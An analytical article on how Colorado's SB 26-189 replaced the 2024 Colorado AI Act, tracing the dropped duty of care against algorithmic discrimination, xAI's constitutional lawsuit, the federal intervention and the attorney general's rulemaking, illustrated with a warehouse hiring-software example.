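# What Colorado dropped when SB 26-189 replaced its 2024 AI Act

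## How Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, is a 2024 state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a public benefit. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. On 14 May 2026, he signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repeals the 2024 act and replaces it with a narrower law from 1 January 2027. The 2024 act required businesses to look for discrimination in these systems and reduce it. The 2026 act drops that requirement and relies mainly on telling people that a system helped make a decision about them and letting them correct its data and ask for a human reviewer. It leaves discrimination to be handled under existing anti-discrimination laws.

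### One hiring decision under two laws

Suppose a grocery chain with several hundred employees advertises a warehouse job in Denver, and 400 people apply. The chain licenses software that scores each application. A recruiter opens only the 40 with the highest scores. One of the other 360 applicants, a Denver resident, gets a rejection email the next day.

Both laws cover this case. They call the company that makes and sells the software the developer, the chain that uses it the deployer, and the applicant a consumer. The rejection is a consequential decision, meaning one that affects access to, or the terms of, something on a statutory list. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* lists eight categories: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The Colorado General Assembly's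 *Senate Bill 26-189* drops legal services. It also narrows housing to the lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado, and employment to work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, which probably leaves out many contractors.

The acts differ more in which software they cover. The 2024 act covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A substantial factor is an AI output that assists the decision and is capable of altering its outcome. The 2026 act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences a consequential decision, which it calls "covered ADMT". The technology need not be AI, but it must process personal data and use computation to produce an output, such as a score, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. A fixed points formula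 could therefore qualify, though the act excludes calculators, databases and simple spreadsheets that need human analysis. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The reach of this test is already in dispute.

The warehouse score meets both tests because it determines which applications the recruiter reads. Under the 2026 act, a tool that only guides or assists a decision can count, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

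The replacement mainly changes the chain's duties to the applicant. Under the 2024 act, the chain would have had to take reasonable care to protect her from algorithmic discrimination, the act's term for unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group caused by using an AI system. It would also have had to run a risk management program, assess the software's impact at least once a year, and give her the principal reasons for the rejection. The 2026 act contains none of these duties. It treats the rejection as an adverse outcome and gives the chain 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, and explain how to correct her data and ask for human review.

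### From one signature to the next

Polis and the technology industry called for revisions to the 2024 act from the moment he signed it because they were concerned that it would inhibit innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The act's duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers later moved the date to 30 June 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts in *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

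In fall 2025 Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, whose recommendations shaped the eventual bill, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The governor released the group's draft in March 2026. It replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with transparency notices, and the governor's office said that both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it, Bloomberg Government reported. Much of the 2026 act was already in that draft. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes two provisions that the act kept, a three-year record-keeping duty and a plan for the attorney general to write rules on notices, since a useful notice in lending may differ from one in hiring.

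The draft's liability rules changed more. The draft made the developer liable for discriminatory results when the deployer used the software as designed, and the deployer liable when it altered the software or used it in an unintended way. The 2026 act divides fault between the two according to their share in the violation, although a developer is still not liable for uses it did not intend, market or contract for.

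On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the 2024 act on constitutional grounds, chiefly free speech. The U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, which Bloomberg Government called the Trump administration's first step in litigation to limit state regulation of AI. That same day xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might soon change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April.

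At that point lawmakers had not yet introduced a replacement bill, and about two weeks of the session remained. Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 act, told Bloomberg Government that such timing was "par for the course" on a subject this complex. Senator Robert Rodriguez, also a sponsor of the 2024 act, introduced the bill with Senator James Coleman on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's bill history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), records a 34–1 vote in the Senate on 7 May and a 57–6 vote in the House on 9 May. The House had amended the bill on 8 May, so it went back to the Senate, which accepted the amendments and passed it again, 34–1, on 12 May. Polis signed it on 14 May.

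### Whether the 2024 act was ever in force

Commentators disagree about what happened to the 2024 act on 30 June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) that it "will not take effect". On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) described 30 June as the country's first real AI enforcement deadline. Zweifel-Keegan, writing in November, called the act "never implemented". Each account is partly right, but the statutory text is fairly clear on whether the act formally took effect.

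Section 1 of the 2026 act repeals the old text in part 17 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act and replaces it with the new text. Section 5 sets the act's effective date as 1 January 2027, except for a few provisions that took effect on passage. These include instructions to the attorney general to write rules on disclosures and consumer rights, a power for the insurance commissioner to update notice rules, and an appropriation of $46,190 for the Department of Law. The repeal of the 2024 duties is not among the exceptions, and the act does not postpone those duties again. Section 5 also limits the new law to decisions that deployers make on or after 1 January 2027.

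The 2024 text therefore remained law for the second half of 2026, and its duties formally took effect on 30 June. The effective date of 14 May 2026 on the legislature's page for the bill applies only to the few exceptions.

The attorney general's office also treated the 2024 text as still in force. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) cited section 6-1-1707 "as enacted by SB24-205" as one source of the department's power to make rules. In the 2026 act, that section number covers liability for discrimination instead, so the citation makes sense only if the 2024 version was still law. The draft rules themselves (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) contain the same citation.

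A drafting error may explain why the department needed the older section. The 2026 act's general rulemaking power is in section 1706(5), but the list of provisions that took effect on passage instead includes 1706(6), which concerns adding parties to lawsuits. Read literally, the act delays the general power until January 2027. The department's citation of the older section is weaker evidence about the duties on businesses, because the 2024 rulemaking power never depended on the 30 June start date. The argument about those duties depends on section 5.

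From 30 June the grocery chain formally owed its applicants everything in the 2024 act, but in practice nobody could hold it to that. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which ruled out private lawsuits. In the motion of 24 April, Weiser had stated that he "does not intend to enforce" the 2024 act or any replacement until the rulemaking was over. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) and StateScoop both quote this passage.

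Unlike a statement of intent, the court order issued three days later is binding. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) forbids the attorney general to begin enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. The protection covers every business, since nothing in the order limits it to xAI. It depends on when the violation happened, not on when the attorney general acts, so as long as the order stands, Weiser cannot wait for the protected period to end and then pursue a company for what it did in September 2026.

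The attorney general had agreed to the order, which did not suspend the 2024 act or find it unconstitutional. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung wrote, as one reason for granting the pause, that it "does not negatively impact nonparties". That is debatable, because the people these systems screened after 30 June were also nonparties, and the order kept the only official who could enforce the act from doing so on their behalf.

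"Never enforced" accurately describes the 2024 act. "Never took effect" is too strong, but "never implemented" is fair if it means that the state never adopted rules under the act or acted on a violation. Tech Times gave the correct date, but the court had already ruled out enforcement by then.

The order will probably outlast the 2024 act, because it also covers any replacement that the legislature enacted in the same session. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of rules to file its request. If Weiser adopted rules on 31 December 2026 and xAI used all 28 days, it would file on 28 January 2027. Even if the court ruled that same day, the order would shield violations up to 11 February, and briefs and a decision would realistically take longer. Bloomberg Government read the order to mean that the passage of replacement legislation could also start the 28 days. The wording is a little loose,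 but the more natural reading is that the 28 days start only when the rules are adopted. Businesses must comply with the 2026 act from 1 January 2027, even if the attorney general cannot yet pursue them.

### The rules under the 2026 act

The 2026 act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what deployers tell people after an adverse outcome and on the rights to correction and human review. He may also adopt other rules, including rules on what it means to materially influence a decision.

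The Colorado Attorney General's office took informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed draft rules on 11 August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft, numbered 4 CCR 904-6, also covers a separate 2026 law on chatbots, House Bill 26-1263. People had to comment by 4 September to influence the next version, which the office planned to circulate by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October.

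The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The Electronic Privacy Information Center testified there and, with two other advocacy groups, pressed for stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups objected the same day to the short time for compliance and to possible conflicts with existing laws.

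The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the rules to take effect no sooner than 12 months after their final publication, but the interim draft kept the 1 January date. The draft's cover letter said instead that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses came into compliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on the Chamber's behalf that this statement does not bind later enforcement decisions and that the letter never defines the quoted phrase. The objection to the letter is sound, but the federal order probably does give businesses firm protection for the opening weeks of 2027.

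The rules may also restore the requirement that deployers give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, which the legislature removed in the 2026 act. The Colorado Department of Law described its August draft as requiring those reasons.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the attorney general had adopted final rules. The Chamber had not expected them until shortly before 1 January.

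### The changes by section

The section numbers below omit the prefix "6-1-", so 1703(2) means section 6-1-1703(2) of the Colorado Revised Statutes. The two acts often use the same section number for different subjects.

| Change | Element | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | 1702(1), 1703(1) | None |
| Dropped | Deployer's risk management program | 1703(2) | None |
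| Dropped | Impact assessments and yearly review for discrimination | 1703(3) | None |
| Dropped | Public statements on systems in use and how the business manages their risks | 1702(4), 1703(5) | None |
| Dropped | Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | 1702(5), 1703(7) | None |
| Dropped | Principal reasons for an adverse decision | 1703(4)(b)(I) | None in the act; the August draft rules would require them |
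| Dropped | General duty to disclose that a person is dealing with AI | 1704 | None; House Bill 26-1263 has a duty for chatbots |
| Weakened | Developer's documentation for deployers | 1702(2)–(3), including how the developer tested for and reduced discrimination | 1702(1)–(2), still covers uses, training data, known risks and limits, and instructions, but not tests for discrimination |
| Weakened | Notice before a decision | 1703(4)(a), directly to the person where possible | 1704(1)–(2), a prominent public notice is enough |
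| Weakened in part | Human review | 1703(4)(b)(III), if technically feasible | 1705(1)(a)(II), if commercially reasonable, but with a stricter definition of review in 1701(15) |
| Kept, with limits | Correction of personal data | 1703(4)(b)(II) | 1705(1), not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Kept | Enforcement by the attorney general alone | 1706(1) | 1706(1) |
| Kept | No new right for individuals to sue | 1706(6) | 1706(4), 1709(1) |
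| Added | 30-day deadline for disclosures after an adverse outcome | None | 1704(3) |
| Added | 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, until 2030 | None; 1706(3) had a defense for businesses that found and fixed violations themselves | 1706(3) |
| Added | Division of fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases | None | 1707(2), (5) |
| Added | Limits on contracts that shift discrimination liability to the other party | None | 1707(7) |
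| Added | Three-year compliance records for developers and deployers | 1703(3)(f), deployers' impact assessments only | 1702(4), 1703 |

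## The duty of care against algorithmic discrimination

The 2024 act required developers (section 1702(1)) and deployers (section 1703(1)) to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. Most of the act's other requirements supported this duty. The developer's duty covered only risks arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system, but the deployer's duty had no such limit. If the grocery chain had licensed the software to score applicants and then used it to choose which warehouse workers to lay off, the chain would have had to consider the risks of the new use, but the vendor probably would not.

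The act exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments, but they still owed the duty of care.

### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

Under the act, algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disadvantaged people because of a protected trait. The protected traits were age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status and any other classification that state or federal law protects. The trait could be "actual or perceived", so software could discriminate on national origin if it wrongly inferred from an applicant's surname that she was born abroad and marked her down for it.

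"Treatment" and "impact" correspond to two kinds of discrimination. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for the warehouse job, and that the 40 applications the recruiter opens come from 28 men and 12 women, so the software has passed 14% of the men and 6% of the women. If it lowers a score because the applicant is a woman, that is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Suppose instead that the software never processes anyone's sex but deducts points for any employment gap longer than six months, and that more of the women have such gaps because they stayed home with children. The unequal effect of this neutral rule is disparate impact, in the legal sense, only if the chain cannot sufficiently justify the rule, usually by the needs of the job.

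The act contained no test of its own for when a disparity was "unlawful," and the most natural reading is that it borrowed the test from existing anti-discrimination law. On that reading, the gap between 14% and 6% is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish algorithmic discrimination.

Businesses were not sure a court would read the act that way. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (December 2024), the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked to replace "unlawful differential treatment or impact" with "a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination laws". If "unlawful" already had that meaning, the amendment would have changed little. The act's list of traits gave businesses some reason to worry. It included limited English proficiency, which other laws do not protect in every setting, so either the act made new conduct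 unlawful or that part of the list sometimes had no effect. The narrower reading still seems better because the act never set out a new standard, but the legislature could have settled the question with one more clause.

The act also excluded some things from the definition. A business could run a system for the sole purpose of testing for discrimination and reducing it. Such tests often have to sort results by race or sex, and under the exclusion the test itself would not count as discrimination. A business could also use a system for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The chain could have used software to advertise the warehouse job where more women would see it. The exclusion did not mention choosing from the pool, so it probably would not have protected a chain that added points to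 women's scores. Private clubs that are not open to the public were also exempt.

### A duty about conduct

The act did not define reasonable care. The phrase comes from negligence law, where courts ask what a careful person would have done, given how likely a harm was, how serious it would be and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party that fails to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. No court ever applied the formula to the 2024 act, and losing a chance at a job is harder to value in money than losing a barge. But the formula does illustrate the duty, which concerned the precautions a business took in light of what it knew or should have known.

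A business could therefore breach the duty before anyone had proved an injury. A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence suit has to prove harm to win, but the attorney general did not have to prove it to enforce the act. Any violation was an unfair trade practice, and xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives the penalty as $20,000 per violation.

A business could also meet the duty and still end up with a disparity. It could meet the duty even if the disparity was unlawful, provided it had taken reasonable steps and other careful businesses would have missed the problem too. The rejected applicant might then win a case under existing discrimination law against a chain that had met its duty of care.

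### How the rebuttable presumption worked

A business cannot easily know in advance whether a court will find that it was careful enough. The act reduced this uncertainty by requiring courts, in enforcement actions, to presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if the deployer had complied with section 1703 and any further rules from the attorney general. For the grocery chain, this mainly meant running a risk management program, assessing the software's impact and giving applicants the required information. Developers received the same presumption if they complied with section 1702, chiefly by documenting their systems and reporting known risks.

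The attorney general could have rebutted the presumption by proving that the chain had been careless despite its paperwork. An email in which a manager acknowledged the gap between men and women and decided to ignore it might have been enough. A deployer that skipped the paperwork would have lost the presumption, but the attorney general would still have had to prove that it had been careless. He could also have penalized the missing paperwork as a separate violation.

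The drafting was slightly circular. The presumption of reasonable care protected a business that "complied with this section", and the section included the duty of care. Read literally, the text required a deployer to show that it had used reasonable care before the court would presume that it had. A court would probably have read the phrase as covering only the section's other requirements, because otherwise the presumption would have had no effect.

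Section 1706(5) limited the presumption to actions by the attorney general. If the rejected applicant sued the chain under an existing discrimination law, the chain could not have used the presumption against her. She also could not have based a claim on the duty of care, because the act gave individuals no right to sue.

### Three hiring cases

Suppose the chain's personnel manager receives a report that shows the gap between 14% and 6%. The vendor explains that most of it comes from the deduction for employment gaps, that this deduction hardly improves the software's predictions, and that the chain can switch it off for free. The chain does nothing. This is a clear breach, because the chain knew of the risk, the remedy cost nothing, and the chain would struggle to defend a deduction that improves the predictions so little. The chain is in breach even though nobody there wanted to hire fewer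 women. A full set of assessments would have earned the chain the presumption, but the report and the vendor's explanation would probably have rebutted it.

Now suppose the gap comes from a lifting test whose results the software includes in its score. The job involves moving heavy boxes all day. The chain has checked that the test predicts who can do this safely, and it has looked for a test that works as well and excludes fewer women but found none. Anti-discrimination law would probably accept the remaining disparity. Because the disparity would then be lawful, it would not be algorithmic discrimination, and the chain would have met its duty even though the software kept selecting more men.

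That case becomes harder if the chain never checked the test and a court later finds the test justified. The result is lawful, but the chain took a foreseeable risk that it would not be. Because section 1703(1) concerned risks, the attorney general could have argued that the chain still breached its duty. Businesses would have had some reason to find this unfair, but an attorney general who had to choose between cases would have had little reason to bring this one.

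In the last case, the vendor trained its software on records of people whom warehouses had hired, and never compared its scores for men and women or for different races. Nobody has shown that the scores are biased. The vendor can truthfully deny that it knew of any risk, but the act also covered foreseeable risks. A model that learns from past hiring can repeat the preferences of past managers, and a company that sold hiring software in 2026 should have known that. The vendor would probably have breached its duty even if nobody could prove that the software had harmed an applicant. It would also have struggled to earn the presumption, because section 1702(2) required it to document how it had evaluated the system for discrimination.

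The 2026 act changes this vendor's position the most. The vendor must still tell deployers about the risks it knows of, but the act does not require it to look for any, so it has less to disclose if it never tests.

### Liability without intent

The 2024 act passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Its replacement passed by much wider margins two years later. In his signing letter, Polis asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the act took effect, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported.

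His main legal objection concerned intent. Laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, he wrote, but this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reexamine the idea, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* makes a stronger objection, arguing that statistical patterns alone would have been enough to establish discrimination under the act.

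Neither objection describes the law very well. Federal employment law has covered disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. xAI lists Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and other federal statutes, along with their Colorado counterparts, as laws that "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. But elsewhere in the complaint, where it needs to show that Colorado had a less restrictive alternative, xAI describes much the same laws as targeting intentional conduct "with precision". A statistical disparity that existing law allows was not "unlawful", so it fell outside the definition of algorithmic discrimination.

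The sentences that imposed the duty required only reasonable care, so the act also did not make businesses liable for results as such. Governor Polis complained that the act regulated results, while xAI objected that the duty applied "regardless of whether discrimination is intended or in fact occurs". xAI's description is closer to the text. The act's section headings may have caused some of the confusion, because they refer to a "duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination". Polis's letter described the duty in similar terms, as a passage in JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* shows.

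The governor may have thought that a business that means no harm should not face state penalties. That position is coherent, but a law limited to intent would not cover untested software, because software has no intentions and a vendor that never tests its product usually does not intend to disadvantage anyone. It probably would not cover the chain that ignored a free fix either. To cover those cases, a state needs a standard that does not require intent. Negligence is one such standard, and it is much milder than liability for every disparity.

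### Cost and vagueness

Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez set out the economic objection in an open letter (State of Colorado, 2024). Local businesses had told them that a broad definition of AI, together with "proactive disclosure requirements", could impose prohibitive costs, destroy jobs and make it harder to raise capital. The officials proposed focusing on the riskiest systems, and on developers rather than small companies that use AI inside ordinary software. They also wanted the attorney general to investigate problems "after the fact" instead of requiring businesses to disclose them in advance.

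Lawmakers came close to such a change in a special session in August 2025. Senate Bill 25B-004 originally would have replaced most of the act with a light transparency law, according to xAI, but the legislature passed only a delay. That month Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic".

The 2024 letter gave no figures for the costs, and its concerns were more about the act's scope and paperwork than about the duty of care. Lawmakers could have cut the paperwork and kept the duty, but businesses earned the presumption by doing the paperwork. Without the paperwork, they would have faced a general standard with no reliable way to show that they had met it, and some might have preferred to do the assessments.

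xAI argues that the act was so vague that it violated the constitutional right to due process. It asks who has to perceive a "perceived" trait, and how far back "historical discrimination" goes. Does it include the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century? It points out that the act never defined reasonable care, and that it let Weiser both write the rules and decide whom to prosecute under them.

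Reasonable care is a vague standard, like many in civil law, but drivers, doctors and landlords are able to work under it. The presumption also gave businesses something close to a checklist. Weiser could have made it more exact by rule but never did, so businesses had less guidance in June 2026 than the legislature had planned.

The vagueness argument is stronger when applied to which software the act covered. A "substantial factor" in a decision included "any use" of AI to generate content about a person that then served as a basis for the decision. xAI gives the example of judges who have an AI system compile a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants, with their law schools and grades. The act excluded systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task", which might have exempted the spreadsheet, and reasonable care would not require much of someone copying grades into a table. Still, a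 business should not need a lawyer to find out whether its spreadsheet is a high-risk system. A narrower definition of the systems covered would fix that. The 2026 act attempts one with its test of material influence, and lawmakers could have combined such a test with a duty of care.

### xAI's free speech claims

Two of the complaint's six counts rest on the First Amendment. xAI argues that building Grok, its general-purpose language model, is a form of expression, like designing a video game. It says the duty of care would have forced it to change Grok's training data, restrict its answers or otherwise redesign it to match Colorado's views on fairness. The duty applied only to certain subjects, such as hiring and lending, and the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted some efforts to increase diversity. xAI therefore argues that the state was regulating speech by its content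 and viewpoint. Courts uphold such laws only if the state has a compelling interest and chooses the least restrictive way to pursue it. xAI also argues that Grok's users have a right to receive its answers unaltered.

This argument is hard to sustain because the act regulated the use of AI in decisions about people. A score that determines whether a recruiter reads an application is part of the hiring process, and discrimination law applies to hiring even when it involves words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court similarly reasoned that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech because it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". The argument is stronger for a general model that answers open-ended questions than for a vendor whose only product is a hiring score.

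Under section 1705(4), the act also imposed no obligation that would adversely affect anyone's freedom of speech. But a business would still have had to guess which of its speech was protected.

xAI probably overstates what the duty would have required of it. It asserts that every method of taking reasonable care involves altering a model's training data, its architecture or its fine-tuning, but one of the methods it then describes is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. This leaves the trained model as it is. So do testing, warnings to customers and contracts that rule out certain uses. xAI's consumer terms already forbid people to use Grok for automated decisions about credit, employment or housing, and since a developer's duty covered only intended and contracted uses, the public chatbot was probably outside it for those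 purposes. The terms for business customers contain no such express ban. The duty would have mattered there.

The second free speech claim concerns the documents that developers had to produce about how they evaluate and reduce discrimination. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to state purely factual and uncontroversial information in its advertising. xAI replies that the documents are not advertising and that few subjects are more controversial than what counts as discrimination. It cites *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision from the same federal district, as applying the stricter standard to compelled statements about a product's risks. That decision gives this claim more support than xAI has for its attack on the duty itself. xAI also suggests that Colorado could test models and publish the results. That would work for a public chatbot but much less well for a private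 hiring tool that the state cannot use without the vendor's help. If xAI had won on this point, the duty of care could have survived, but developers would have lost their main way to earn the presumption.

### Interstate commerce and equal protection

The act protected any Colorado resident, even when the decision took place outside Colorado. xAI imagines a health care company with no offices in the state that uses Grok in a medical decision about a Coloradan who is outside the state. xAI, which is based in California, could then be liable under Colorado law for something that happened entirely elsewhere. This example is fair, but xAI's claim that it could be liable no matter how unforeseeable the discrimination was contradicts the act's words "known or reasonably foreseeable". xAI acknowledges that the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to forbid state laws merely because they affect other states,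 and relies instead on a narrower rule against directly regulating transactions in other states. Lawmakers could have met most of this objection by limiting the act to decisions with a real connection to Colorado.

xAI further argues that the burden on interstate commerce outweighed the benefit, which it calls speculative because the legislature made no findings that AI systems discriminate. The act indeed contains none. Yet to show how controversial the subject is, xAI cites lawsuits that accuse Workday's hiring software, a State Farm system for screening insurance claims and SafeRent's tenant-screening software of discrimination. Allegations are not findings, but they are hard to square with the idea that the problem is speculative.

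The equal protection claim concerns the exclusion for widening applicant pools. xAI argues that the state approved of discrimination when it served diversity and condemned it otherwise, and that a developer could escape the duty by building a system solely to increase diversity. Software that chooses among applicants would not have qualified for the exclusion, because its purpose is not solely to expand the pool. But software that showed a job advertisement only to people of one race, to make the pool more diverse, might have qualified. A state needs a very strong justification for approving that, and Colorado gave none in the act. This may be xAI's best constitutional claim, but it targets one line of a definition, which lawmakers, and possibly a court, could have removed without removing the duty of care.

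The Justice Department intervened with a broader equal protection claim, objecting both to the diversity exclusion and to the requirement itself that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. If courts accepted the second objection, the consequences would go well beyond Colorado, because any employer that tries to reduce a racial disparity has to pay attention to race. Justice Antonin Scalia raised this conflict between disparate-impact rules and equal protection in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which the Supreme Court decided on other grounds.

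Looking at race or sex to find a disparity is different, though, from giving people points for their race or sex. When the grocery chain switches off the deduction for employment gaps, it applies one rule to every applicant. If it added points for being a woman, it would be treating men worse because of their sex, and the act's definition protected men as well. Developers might overcorrect, as xAI warns, and so cause the discrimination that the act was meant to prevent. But unlawful overcorrection in choosing among applicants would itself have been algorithmic discrimination, so the duty of care covered that risk too.

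### The executive order on state AI laws

The intervention followed from a policy that President Trump announced on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365. The order set out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially overriding state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. It also created an AI Litigation Task Force, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or a court to override one. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national legislation.

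The order singled out the Colorado act, warning in the passage xAI quotes that it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The quotation omits the word "unlawful", which limited the act's definition to unlawful differential treatment or impact. If a gap in scores reflects a real difference in people's ability to do the job, an employer can ordinarily justify the gap and does not need to falsify results. The order's concern is more reasonable for some technical methods of reducing bias, which can make a model less accurate. The duty of reasonable care let a business weigh accuracy against bias but gave it little guidance on how to balance them.

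The administration also argued that 50 different state regimes would burden AI companies and that the country needed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In 2024, the State of Colorado letter had made a similar complaint about a patchwork of state laws. This argument applies to almost any state AI law, including the 2026 act, and gives no particular reason to drop a duty of care. Weiser shared some of the concerns about the 2024 act but disagreed with the administration's remedy. He said he would challenge the executive order if the administration withheld federal money from Colorado because of the act.

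Federal criticism continued after the repeal. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new Trump administration proposal against state AI laws named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in July 2026, two months after Polis signed the replacement.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The federal court paused the case on 27 April 2026 without ruling on any of these arguments. *xAI v. Weiser*, a case summary (Gibson, 2026), listed it as ongoing on 1 June. xAI's next step is to file, within 28 days, either its request for a preliminary injunction or an amended complaint. If the 28 days start only when Weiser adopts rules, they had apparently not started by early December. HR Dive (2026) and Bloomberg Government instead counted them from Polis's signature, which would make the deadline 11 June.

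The duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exclusion disappear on 1 January 2027, so the claims that depend on them will probably become moot. An amended complaint would therefore make more sense than the original. xAI could try to redirect its claim about compelled disclosures at the documents that the 2026 act still requires from developers.

The lawsuit probably didn't lead Colorado to drop the duty. The governor's working group had published a draft without it on 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued. The executive order was three months old when the draft came out and may have had some influence, but Polis had been asking for changes since the day he signed the 2024 act. The lawsuit and the federal intervention probably gave lawmakers a stronger reason to finish the replacement before the session ended in May.

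## What anti-discrimination law still covers

Opponents of the duty of care often argued that Colorado did not need it because discrimination is illegal whether a manager or a computer program does it. Senator Mark Baisley sponsored a bill based on this argument in the special session of August 2025. His bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Clarifying Anti-Discrimination Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have replaced the 2024 act with a declaration that every state ban on discrimination applies regardless of the technology used. It would also have made a technology's creator liable only for discrimination that it intended, directed or knowingly aided. The bill did not pass, but Baisley later co-sponsored the 2026 act, which starts from the same premise but omits that limit on liability.

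Using software has never been a defense to discrimination. But that made the 2024 act's duty of care redundant only if the remaining law leads businesses to take the same precautions, or at least gives the people they harm a realistic way to win a discrimination claim.

### What the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act forbids

The main state law is the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA). It covers the workplace, housing and public accommodations (roughly, businesses that serve the public), as *Chapter 10* of a Colorado practice guide explains. In employment, the Colorado Revised Statutes prohibit discrimination based on race, color, ancestry, national origin, religion, creed, sex, gender identity or expression, sexual orientation, marital status, age or disability. This list omits limited proficiency in English, which the 2024 act named. If the grocery chain's software marks down an applicant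 for clumsy English, she has to argue that this is discrimination based on national origin.

CADA mostly regulates employers, but it also forbids any person, "whether or not an employer", to aid or abet a discriminatory practice. A software vendor could fall under that clause. In 1988 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the insurer Travelers had violated CADA by writing an employer's group policy that did not cover normal pregnancy and childbirth, although nobody had shown that Travelers intended to break the law. Hiring software is similar to that policy because an outside company designs it and an employer adopts it. A court could still distinguish the two, because the insurer's exclusion was visible in the policy and a vendor may not know what its model has learned.

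An applicant can prove discrimination in two ways. For disparate treatment, she has to show that the chain rejected her because of a protected trait, which is difficult if the software never processes anyone's sex. For disparate impact, Colorado courts generally follow the steps of federal employment law. She first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity, and the chain then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, she can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that affects women less and that the chain refuses to adopt. Federal law lets a plaintiff challenge a whole selection process if its elements cannot be separated, so she may not have to isolate the deduction for employment gaps.

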